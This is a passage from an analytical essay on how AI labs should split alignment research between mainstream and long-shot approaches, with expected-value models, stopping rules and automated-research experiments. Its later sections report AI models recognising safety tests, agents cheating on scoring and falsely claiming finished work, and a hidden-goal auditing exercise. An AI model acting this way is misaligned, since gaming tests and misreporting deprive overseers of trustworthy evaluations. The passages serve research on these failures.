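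The claim that others would build with less care also needs more support than labs usually give it. It holds only if rivals would reach the same dangerous capabilities about as soon without the lab, and if the lab's presence makes the outcome safer. Häggström's account of the industry's history gives reason to doubt it. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have been right about the others, but each added a competitor to the race. Häggström compares this reasoning to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. He accepts that it helps explain what the companies do but denies that it excuses them.

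Anthropic's financial interest is a further reason for caution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's argument could still be right, but somebody without a stake in the answer should check whether the company's presence makes AI safer.

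### What a lab owes if it builds anyway

If Häggström's taxi driver ignores his passengers and decides to jump the bridge, he should at least make sure that everyone is wearing a seat belt. This is a conditional duty, because it applies only if he jumps. Even if the belts halved the risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, jumping to save five minutes would still be wrong.

"If you build, you must at least do serious alignment research" is a conditional duty. A lab that does the research has met it, but this does not show that the lab was entitled to build.

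| What the lab does | If building is wrong | If building with precautions is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Does not build | Acts rightly | Acts permissibly |
| Builds and does the research | Does wrong, but less than it might | Acts permissibly |
| Builds without doing the research | Does a greater wrong | Does wrong |

In both columns, a lab that builds models must do the research, so people can agree on this duty even if they disagree about whether anyone should build them. A critic can demand that a lab spend more on alignment without endorsing its next model, and the lab can accept that demand without admitting that it should close.

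The table also shows that the implications of a low chance of success depend on whether the lab will build the system anyway. If a lab's only justification for building a dangerous system is that L will make it safe, a 2% chance of success is a strong argument against building it. If the lab is going to build it regardless, the same 2% may be a reason to try L, since a small reduction in risk is better than none. A critic who says the plan will probably fail and a researcher who says it is worth trying can therefore both be right.

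A lab that defends itself by claiming to be more careful than its rivals has a particular reason to accept the conditional duty. If it takes only the precautions that a less careful company would take, its presence makes nobody safer and the defence fails. The lab may still assign the same people to something better than L, but it can hardly reject L because competitors spend nothing on long shots.

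Critics still have reason to worry that the research will serve as a licence. Managers who fund L may feel that they have done their part and become more willing to build. If this makes the lab five percentage points more likely to release a system that adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, the expected risk rises by 0.05 points, which is more than L's benefit. Unlike false assurance, this effect can occur before L produces any results.

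A lab could guard against this by ignoring the work on L when it decides whether to build new models. If it would then decide to stop, it should stop, and its researchers can continue working on L with the models it already has.

### Keeping some people on the less likely approach

Even if every lab chooses its best project, the field may divide its researchers badly. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that a community of scientists often does better if some of its members work on a theory that the evidence does not favour. If they all work on the favoured theory and the evidence is misleading, nobody will be working on the right one.

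In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway, and geologists now accept that continents move. Kitcher thinks geology was better off with this minority, even if du Toit's own choice was irrational on the evidence he had.

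The mathematical argument relies on diminishing returns, which means that each extra person adds less to a crowded method. Consider an example with ten workers and new invented numbers. M is the right method with a probability of 0.9 and L with a probability of 0.02, and they are never both right. If a method is right, n workers will find the solution with a probability of 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so one worker has a 50% chance, two have a 75% chance and three have an 87.5% chance. If n of the ten workers are on M, the chance that the community succeeds is

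0.9 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) + 0.02 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰⁻ⁿ).

| Workers on M | Workers on L | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.899 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.908 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.911 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.910 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.891 |

The best division of ten workers is eight on M and two on L. A tenth worker on M would add less than 0.001 to the chance of success, while the first worker on L adds 0.01. A community of six should put everyone on M, because the sixth worker there still adds 0.014, but a seventh worker should go to L.

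Kitcher gives a general formula for the best number of workers on the more promising method:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k,

where N is the number of workers, p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the two methods are right, and k measures how quickly a method responds to extra workers. In the example, k is about 0.69 and n comes to 7.7. A larger workforce, a faster response or a smaller difference between the methods makes it more likely that the community should split.

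The gain in the example is only about one percentage point, and it depends on M becoming crowded quickly. If each worker using the right method had a 10% rather than a 50% chance of finding the solution, the first 37 workers should all go to M. Iterative alignment has hundreds of staff and may well be crowded enough for the argument to apply, but nobody has measured how fast its returns diminish.

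### When the better theory is much more likely

Kitcher's second model concerns choosing between theories instead of methods, and it is less favourable to long shots. Suppose the community gains 100 units of value if everyone works on a true theory and loses 100 if everyone works on a false one. If the community divides its work so that both theories get a fair chance, the true one has an 80% chance of overcoming its problems and settling the question, which is worth 50 units. Dividing the work is then worth 40 units on average.

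If the theories have probabilities of 51% and 49%, having everyone work on the more probable one is worth only 2 units, so the community should divide. If the probabilities are 98% and 2%, doing so is worth 96 units, so the community should not divide. With these values, the community should divide only if the less probable theory has more than a 30% chance of being true.

Kitcher assumes that being wrong does only as much harm as being right does good, which greatly understates the harm if the mistake could destroy humanity. If the harm were more than 29 times the good, the community should divide its work even when one theory has a 98% chance of being right and the other 2%. This comparison assumes that the community can safely wait until research settles the question. If labs will build advanced AI long before then, continuing to work on both theories is less valuable.

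Kitcher also assumes that people will recognise a right answer when they find it, which is doubtful in alignment. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) studied a similar problem in 2,301 computer simulations. Each simulated scientist was a small neural network that collected data from an artificial world, looked for patterns and copied parts of other scientists' theories. Louis and Dubova could compare how well a theory fitted the data its scientist had collected with how well it described the whole artificial world.

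The simulated scientists consistently overestimated their theories, and did so more as the world became more complex. When they preferred to copy the theories that looked most successful, they got rid of bad theories efficiently but explored fewer possibilities and missed better ones. Simulated scientists are much simpler than real ones, and the result is not evidence about L in particular. Still, it gives a field another reason to keep a minority of researchers on other approaches when M's results look good, because the tests may cover only the part of the problem that M solves.

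### Who should supply the two researchers

Kitcher suggests that ambition could sometimes produce a good division of workers. Suppose that whoever finds the solution wins a prize, and everyone working on the successful method is equally likely to be the winner. When a method becomes crowded, some people can improve their chances by leaving it. But in the ten-worker example, ambition wouldn't lead anyone to L. With everyone on M, each worker has about a 9% chance of the prize, while the first to move to L would have a 1% chance. Nobody would gain by moving until M had more than 90 workers.

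A laboratory director can move a whole group at once, which Kitcher thinks helps when one person alone would achieve very little. But however many people moved to L, they would share at most a 2% chance of success, so somebody has to assign two researchers to it for the sake of the field.

*The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* discusses a similar problem, in which several people on a beach could save a drowning swimmer. The duty first belongs to the group, which must assign it fairly, for instance by drawing straws. One of them, Alice, tries to organise the others, but they refuse. The article concludes that she has a strong moral reason to save the swimmer, and perhaps a humanitarian duty, but that justice does not require her to. It compares her to Charles, who borrows Mary's car with Ben. If they damage it, each owes half the cost of the repair, and Charles does not have to pay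 Ben's half if Ben refuses.

On this view, labs would have to agree on a fair division of the neglected work, and each would then owe only its own share. If two labs each owed one researcher and one lab refused, the other would not have to send a second. The field's chance of success would fall from 0.911 to 0.908 if the refusing lab's researcher worked on M instead.

This is too lenient towards a lab that keeps building. Suppose the car's brakes were failing and Ben refused to help pay for the repair. Charles could not drive through town with the repair half done. He would have to pay for all of it or leave the car parked. Similarly, if a system is too dangerous to build without a certain precaution, a lab that wants to build it must provide the whole precaution, whatever its competitors do. Where the work only adds to the field's chances, as L does in the example, doing a fair share seems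 enough.

Labs also benefit from safety research that others publish. According to an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, anyone who benefits from a practice of rescue must contribute a fair share to it, as sailors do when they help other sailors in danger. A lab that uses other people's alignment methods but funds only work that improves its own products is not contributing its fair share.

Labs may need government support to agree on their shares. Amodei proposes that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, and says some of this would be legally difficult without government support. An agreement about research could have the same problem. Karpf's question of whether the industry should regulate itself also applies, since labs that choose their own shares could count commercially useful work as alignment and leave L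 to somebody else.

Governments also have duties. Rulli and Millum hold that public institutions owe rescue primarily to the people they are responsible for. They add that these institutions can spread the cost so that nobody bears too much, as when taxpayers fund a fire department. Fairness to everyone else who needs public money limits what a government must spend on any one danger. A government could therefore decline to fund L if the money would protect its people better elsewhere, but it could not assume that private companies will pursue whatever the public needs.

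*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It derives this duty from the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still debate the principle's legal content, so a court might not accept the argument. Even if one did, a state could fulfil the duty by restricting dangerous systems, without funding any particular line of research.

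Private funders have the most freedom. If they did not help create the danger, their duty is what The Philosophers' Magazine calls philanthropic, so they can fulfil it in many ways, including by fighting malaria. A foundation that has raised money by promising to support neglected alignment research has taken on a more specific duty.

Labs therefore have the clearest obligation to pay, since they create the risk and hope to profit from it, while governments are best placed to make sure they do. The labs don't all have to contribute in the same way. Just as a fair division on the beach takes account of who can swim, a lab with suitable specialists could work on L while the others share the cost. Having someone else choose the projects would prevent the labs from directing all the money to approaches they already prefer.

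## Starting with small tests and deciding when to stop

A lab that is obligated to do some work on a long shot doesn't have to commit to it all at once. The comparison between L and M has so far treated 20 researcher-years as a single choice, but a lab could put two people on L for a year and look at the results before deciding about the other 18.

### What a first test changes

In the worked case, a first test of L costs 2 researcher-years. L passes 90% of the time if it works and 10% of the time if it does not. Its overall chance of passing is therefore

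0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6%.

Cases where L works account for only 1.8 of those 11.6 percentage points, so a pass raises L's chance of working from 2% to 15.5%. A failure lowers it to about 0.2%.

Suppose the lab spends the other 18 researcher-years on L only if L passes the test. The expected effort falls from 20 researcher-years to 2 + 0.116 × 18, or about 4.1. The test wrongly rejects L in a tenth of the cases where L would have worked, so the lab keeps 0.036 of the 0.04 points of expected benefit.

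The test may also catch some of the failures that people would otherwise have trusted. How many depends on whether the test and the lab miss the same flaws. If their errors are independent, only a tenth of these failures pass the test, and the expected loss from false assurance falls from 0.02 points to 0.002. If the test misses the same flaws as the lab, all of these failures pass and the expected loss stays at 0.02.

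| | Full commitment to L | Test first, independent errors | Test first, same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effort (researcher-years) | 20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Expected benefit (points) | 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Cost of false assurance (points) | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Net reduction in risk (points) | 0.02 | 0.034 | 0.016 |
| Reduction from the same effort on M (points) | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

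M was the better option when the lab had to commit fully, but L is better in both columns if the lab tests it first, assuming that M's benefit is proportional to the effort. If L fails the test, the lab can also move the other 18 researcher-years to M. This plan reduces the risk by about 0.058 points if the errors are independent and 0.040 if they coincide, compared with 0.03 for putting everyone on M from the start.

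Testing first also lowers the chance of success L needs to beat M. L needed 2.5% when the lab had to commit everything, but needs only about 0.4% with a test first and independent errors. A lab that cannot tell whether L's chance is 1% or 2% should therefore run the test in either case. If the errors coincide, L needs about 1.4%, and the lab's estimate is again too rough to decide whether to run the test. The lab may therefore gain more from having outsiders design the test than from refining its estimate of L's chances.

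A real test can mislead in this way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by a Google DeepMind team, describes an exercise in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and colleagues tried to discover it. The post praises the exercise but notes that the colleagues had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so a method could succeed by what amounted to a clever search. Such a method might find nothing in a model that had developed a hidden goal by itself.

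If half of failing approaches passed the test, instead of a tenth, a pass would raise L's chance of success only from 2% to 3.5%. The expected effort would be about 11 researcher-years, and if the errors coincided, L would again be slightly worse than M.

Testing a long shot in stages also weakens a lab's main excuse for ignoring it. A lab can often truthfully say that 20 researcher-years would prevent more harm elsewhere. That is harder to claim about the first 2 researcher-years if they have a good chance of showing whether the other 18 would be worthwhile. If a lab has any duty regarding the long shot, it is more plausibly to give it a fair first test than to complete the research. This assumes that the test is safe, which it would not be if it required building a dangerous system.

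### Which long shot to test first

A lab has to choose which approaches to test and in what order, because even first tests take a lot of researchers' time. Fifty first tests would take 100 researcher-years, so a lab with 20 researcher-years could run only ten. If all ten approaches were like L and independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one passed, but the lab would have no researcher-years left to pursue it.

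In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman found the best order for opening a set of closed boxes, each with an uncertain prize inside and a cost for opening it. In his model, a searcher opens the boxes one at a time, stops whenever she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found.

Weitzman ranks each box by the prize she would need to have already for opening it to be no longer worth the cost. Suppose a box costs c to open and contains a prize V with probability p, and otherwise nothing. If she already has a prize z, opening the box improves her position by V − z with probability p. She breaks even when p(V − z) = c, so the box's rank is

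z = V − c/p.

She should open the boxes from highest rank to lowest, and stop once she has a prize at least as large as the next box's rank.

| | Long shot | Safe bet |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of the prize | 5% | 90% |
| Cost of opening | 1 | 1 |
| Expected gain after the cost | 4 | 8 |
| Weitzman's rank | 80 | 8.9 |

The safe bet has twice the expected gain of the long shot, but the searcher should open the long shot first. If it succeeds, she has 100 and doesn't need the safe bet. If it fails, she has lost 1 and can still open the safe bet. This order has an expected gain of 11.6.

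If she opened the safe bet first and then the long shot whatever the result, she would gain 11.55, which is only slightly worse. The bigger mistake would be to open the safe bet first and stop if it succeeded, which would gain her only 8.4. For a lab, this means a modest success with a popular method is no reason to stop testing ideas that could achieve far more.

The rule can be applied to L by counting what the same effort would have achieved on M as a loss. If L succeeds, it reduces the risk by 2 points. Full commitment to L gives up 0.03 points, so L's rank is 2 − 0.03/0.02, or 0.5 points. Testing L first lowers the expected loss to about 0.006 points, with a 1.8% chance of success, so the rank rises to about 1.7 points. Leaving aside false assurance, L is then worth testing until the lab has another method that does the same job and already reduces the risk by 1.7 points.

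Several of Weitzman's assumptions are doubtful for alignment. His searcher keeps only the best result, but developers often use several safety methods together, so the second-best may still be valuable. The searcher also has unlimited time. If advanced AI were two years away and each test took a year, a lab would have to run tests at the same time to try more than two approaches. Weitzman also assumes that the boxes are independent, whereas many alignment approaches share assumptions. If one approach fails a test, that can be a reason to skip others, and an approach may be worth testing early because its result would be evidence about the rest.

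### Setting a stopping rule

A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, under which an attempt ends. In the worked case, the lab should continue with L as long as its current chance of success multiplied by 2 points is more than the remaining effort would achieve on M. After the first test, the remaining 18 researcher-years would achieve 0.027 points on M, so the lab should continue only if L's chance is above about 1.35%. Passing the test raises that chance to 15.5% and failing lowers it to 0.2%, so the lab should continue after a pass and stop after a failure.

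The threshold falls as the work gets closer to completion. If 8 researcher-years remain, they would be worth only 0.012 points on M, so a 0.6% chance of success is enough to continue. A lab could be right to finish a project that it would not start today, because only the effort still needed counts. If the team announced that it needed 20 more researcher-years, the threshold would rise to 1.5%.

Under this rule, researchers who always believe they are almost finished can keep a project going indefinitely. It helps if they write down beforehand what they expect to have found by a certain date, and if someone outside the project compares the results with that prediction.

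Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how the internal workings of neural networks produce their behaviour, has published a rule for deciding when to stop exploratory projects. The team sets a period in advance, usually two weeks, and aims to drop a direction that shows no promise by then. At the end of the period, researchers look for a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that would show progress towards a safety goal. If they have not found one but want to continue, they should extend the project only once, for a fixed time. The team recommends discussing the decision with someone outside the project.

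Two weeks is a very short time to test an approach with a low chance of success. Suppose an idea that would eventually work has a 20% chance of producing promising results in any given two weeks. After four weeks, the chance that it has produced any is only 36%, so a lab that stopped then would abandon almost two-thirds of such ideas. The team's post describes a real project that might have been abandoned this way. Researchers supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is before they found an internal direction that seemed to represent it. They thought of concrete tests only after that, such as whether strengthening the direction would make the model harder to manipulate.

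The team thinks Lindsey's group can work under looser rules because it has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, where there is a lot to discover. It also accepts that some work, such as designing new network architectures, needs longer periods, and that researchers may treat the two-week mark as a check-in. Someone who fails with one method can try another on the same problem. Under this reading, the rule limits how long researchers continue without making a decision, and a lab could apply it to L without giving up on L after two weeks.

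### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

The same team is the best-documented case of researchers moving away from a long shot. It used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but now works on whatever part of preparing for advanced AI best suits its skills. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained the change and argued that researchers should tie their work to tests on today's models that connect to concrete safety goals.

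Part of the reason was disappointing progress. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools for breaking a network's internal activity into separate features that people may be able to interpret. Researchers measured how accurately the features reproduced the original activity, and this accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much accuracy the tools needed to be useful. The team thinks six months of this work taught it little about whether the idea was right.

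The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The tools did help researchers find things they had not been looking for, so the team did not call them useless. However, it concluded that they did not justify the amount of effort the field was putting into them, and it reduced its own work on them.

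In the worked case, the accuracy score was like a test that L passes 90% of the time whether or not L works. Passing it leaves the chance of success at 2%, no matter how many times researchers run the test.

The team also saw better opportunities elsewhere. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found an internal direction associated with this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. The researchers had repaired a safety test that no longer worked, with only a partial understanding of the model.

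This is good evidence that modest methods can be useful now. It is weaker evidence about how useful complete understanding would be, because nobody has achieved it and so the two can't be compared. The team calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not claim that it is impossible or should stop. Its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They expect one more researcher to achieve more on practical problems than on reverse-engineering, partly because they want results within about ten years and give extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives in two to five.

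### The case for continuing with ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the original goal as his personal view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He concedes that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible, but thinks few results would be more valuable. Developers who know why a method works can better predict when it will stop working. He compares working without this understanding to fixing broken software by changing settings at random until the fault disappears.

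Gao also argues that the work is making measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit, or set of connected parts, of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trains new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. He thinks the next steps could lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

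That would still be very far from a frontier model, and every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. Gao takes these scores to mean there is plenty of room for improvement, but a sceptic could take them as a sign that the goal is out of reach.

One commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might make the answer wrong. The commenter still wants the field to include ambitious work because it may produce new tools and is more likely to apply to very different future systems. Another commenter argues that practical methods are limited. If developers use a signal inside the model to correct its behaviour, the signal becomes more likely to be hidden, whereas a deeper understanding might let them fix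 the cause. This commenter would call a research agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

Both sides therefore accept that some people should pursue the ambitious goal, and they disagree mainly about how to judge progress toward it. Google DeepMind's team wants evidence that the work helps with practical tasks, while Gao accepts evidence that explanations are becoming simpler and more faithful to the network. Gao's measures seem better suited to a project whose practical benefits may come only at the end. But the team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows that researchers can spend a long time improving a metric without learning whether their idea works. A funder could reasonably ask Gao's side to say in advance which result would count against their approach.

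A commenter on the team's post objects more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. The team agrees that undirected research has sometimes been very fruitful, but replies that the hard part is knowing which ideas are great. It also thinks curiosity already draws more researchers to basic science than its value justifies. This may be true of interpretability, but the team says it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

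### Spreading effort over easy and hard cases

Other organisations have had to divide their effort before they knew how hard alignment would be. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic described a range of possibilities. In the optimistic case, existing methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is possible, but extensive scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic said it planned to use a portfolio approach to cover this range.

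Research makes the most difference in the intermediate case, so Anthropic focused much of its work there. If the pessimistic case turned out to be true, it planned to gather evidence that safety methods could not work and warn the world, so that institutions could try to prevent dangerous systems from being built. Even a failed test of L could add to that evidence if it showed why methods like L fail.

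The argument for a portfolio supports covering several possibilities, but it does not determine how much to spend on each. A lab could spend 99% of its budget on the optimistic case and still call that a portfolio. To justify this split, the lab would have to say how likely it considers each case and how much additional work on it would help.

Anthropic's researchers still think the hard part of alignment lies ahead. Jan Leike told Transformer that the company can improve its safeguards step by step as its models improve, but that the problem, though solvable, has not been solved yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment stress-testing team, agrees with him that their methods have not yet been tested on systems smarter than people. If they are right, good results on today's models do not justify neglecting the harder cases.

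Google DeepMind's wider safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, relies more on assumptions about how AI will develop. It assumes that developers will keep using current machine learning methods for the foreseeable future and that capabilities will improve without large sudden jumps. Because nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive, it favours measures that developers could introduce quickly at any time.

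These criteria clearly favor a method that fits into existing training over one that needs ten years of mathematics. This is sensible if the assumptions behind the criteria hold. But when a long shot is valuable mainly because those assumptions might be false, judging it by these criteria ignores the best reason for trying it. A lab that uses such criteria for most of its work could keep a small budget for approaches that would help if capabilities jumped suddenly or if developers abandoned current methods.

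Public funders can support ideas that do not fit any lab's plans. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from public, private and charitable partners. It offered grants of up to £1 million and invited researchers from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. If every grant were for the maximum amount, the fund would pay for about fifteen projects. A fund of this size is better suited to first tests than to large programmes, so somebody else, perhaps a lab, would have to take over the ideas that pass.

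### Stopping because of time, progress elsewhere or lower risk

MIRI worked for years on mathematical approaches to alignment that most other researchers considered unlikely to succeed. At the end of 2020, it announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. By 2024, it had turned mainly to policy work.

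MIRI mostly doubted that its approaches would work soon enough, and it had not proved them unsound. Its decision would therefore be easier to reverse if governments slowed AI development. Its leaders also judged the programme partly by how hopeful they felt about it, which outsiders could hardly check. Another group with the same results might have continued, so MIRI's withdrawal is only modest evidence that others should stop.

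ARIA stopped part of Safeguarded AI because general-purpose models seemed likely to make it unnecessary. It had set aside £59 million for the programme, and the cancelled selection would have given £18 million to one new organisation. Progress elsewhere is a good reason to stop, but a stopping rule based only on a project's own results doesn't account for it. A lab should also check regularly whether somebody else is about to do the work more cheaply.

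In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso gives his full reasons for leaving speculative alignment work. He argues that models keep getting better at following their developers' intentions as developers train them harder. He thinks reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted, is much rarer than the classic theory of AI risk implied. He also cites Cundy and Gleave (2025), who used a lie detector inside a model to train it and reduced its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. The model did not learn to fool the detector, even though the researchers never updated it.

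He expects developers to use each aligned model to help align the next one. The argument is weakest once models become much more capable than the people checking them. Garriga-Alonso replies that current models could not hide a plan to take over, since people can read their reasoning, and that nobody has ever observed them making one. But this evidence comes from models whose reasoning people can still follow, and L would matter most when they no longer can.

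He says he is only fairly convinced that alignment will succeed, and he still wants the field to do "all the obvious things" for alignment and watch for warning signs. But he would rather work on other problems himself, such as factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism, and the danger that one person gains permanent power over everyone else. This is a reasonable way for an individual to compare the marginal value of careers. A lab that builds the systems cannot use this argument as freely, because it is responsible for the danger that remains if he is wrong.

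### Whether automated researchers make first tests cheap enough

In the worked example, a first test takes two years of one person's time. If AI systems could run that test for a few thousand dollars, a lab would have little excuse for leaving a promising idea untested.

Two experiments by Anthropic researchers suggest that some tests are already that cheap. *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports the first, in which a weak model supervised the training of a stronger one. The aim was to make the strong model perform as well as it would have with correct supervision. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. A group of AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

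The score on this task is easy to calculate, but Anthropic notes in its technical report that this is not true of most alignment research. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement also disappeared when Anthropic tried the result in production. In the worked case, this would be like L passing its first test but not working where the lab needed it.

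In the second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, five AI agents worked on each of the ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. They searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

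An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while the human researchers in the comparison were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, excluding processors, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. On the seven failures for which humans also proposed ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, though, and the agents' score was inflated by luck because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The experiment shows that agents can cheaply try many methods, as a first test requires, but not that they have better ideas than experienced researchers.

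The agents also did not explore widely. The same basic technique appeared in 98% of their methods on flattery and 95% on power seeking. They followed the dominant literature, where a neglected approach is least likely to appear. When the researchers made agents reject ideas that were not novel enough, the results were better on power seeking and worse on flattery in a separate test using simulated conversations. A lab that wants agents to test approaches with a low chance of success will probably have to tell them which ones.

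The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

Unintended errors may be harder to deal with. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if the AI agents are not trying to sabotage anything. Much of alignment research consists of tasks that have no clear standard and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a result on today's models implies about future ones. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the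 remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people do not notice. Agents built from the same model may also all make the same mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI do not measure how often this happens in alignment research, but they cite evidence of related problems from AI developers' own tests. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors, but they may catch fewer as the work becomes harder to check.

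Suppose automation cuts the time needed for a first test from 2 researcher-years to 0.1 without changing its accuracy. Testing fifty approaches like L would then take 5 researcher-years instead of 100. On average, 5.8 of them would pass, but only 0.9 of those would work, and the rest would be false alarms. Following up all the passes, at 18 researcher-years each, would take about 104 researcher-years, more than the lab has.

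A second small test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's errors. If it were equally accurate, it would leave an average of 1.3 approaches, each with a 62% chance of working, and following them up would take about 23 researcher-years. If the same AI model ran both tests and made the same mistakes, the second would remove hardly any of the false alarms. How much the lab gains from automation therefore depends on the correlated errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. The lab would do better to use a different model, a different kind of test or a human expert for the second round.

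Automation also helps some approaches much more than others. Agents can work on a mathematical proof because a computer can check each step, although people must still decide whether the theorem describes the danger they care about. Gao's measures of how faithfully a circuit explains a model also suit automation, since agents could try thousands of variations and compare the scores. But some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, so each test of a remedy would be slow and expensive even if the agents cost little. Agents also can't test whether L can control a system more capable than any that exists, because they have no such system to test it on.

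Cheap tests therefore oblige labs to try more approaches, but mainly those that can be tested quickly and reliably. Like the passer-by with the rope, a lab that already runs such agents and could safely test an approach for a few thousand dollars would need an unusual reason to refuse. A 2% chance of success would not be reason enough. For approaches without a quick and trustworthy test, the lab must still decide whether to spend years of its researchers' time. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing between research directions among the tasks that are hard to supervise, so a lab should be slow to leave that decision to the agents.
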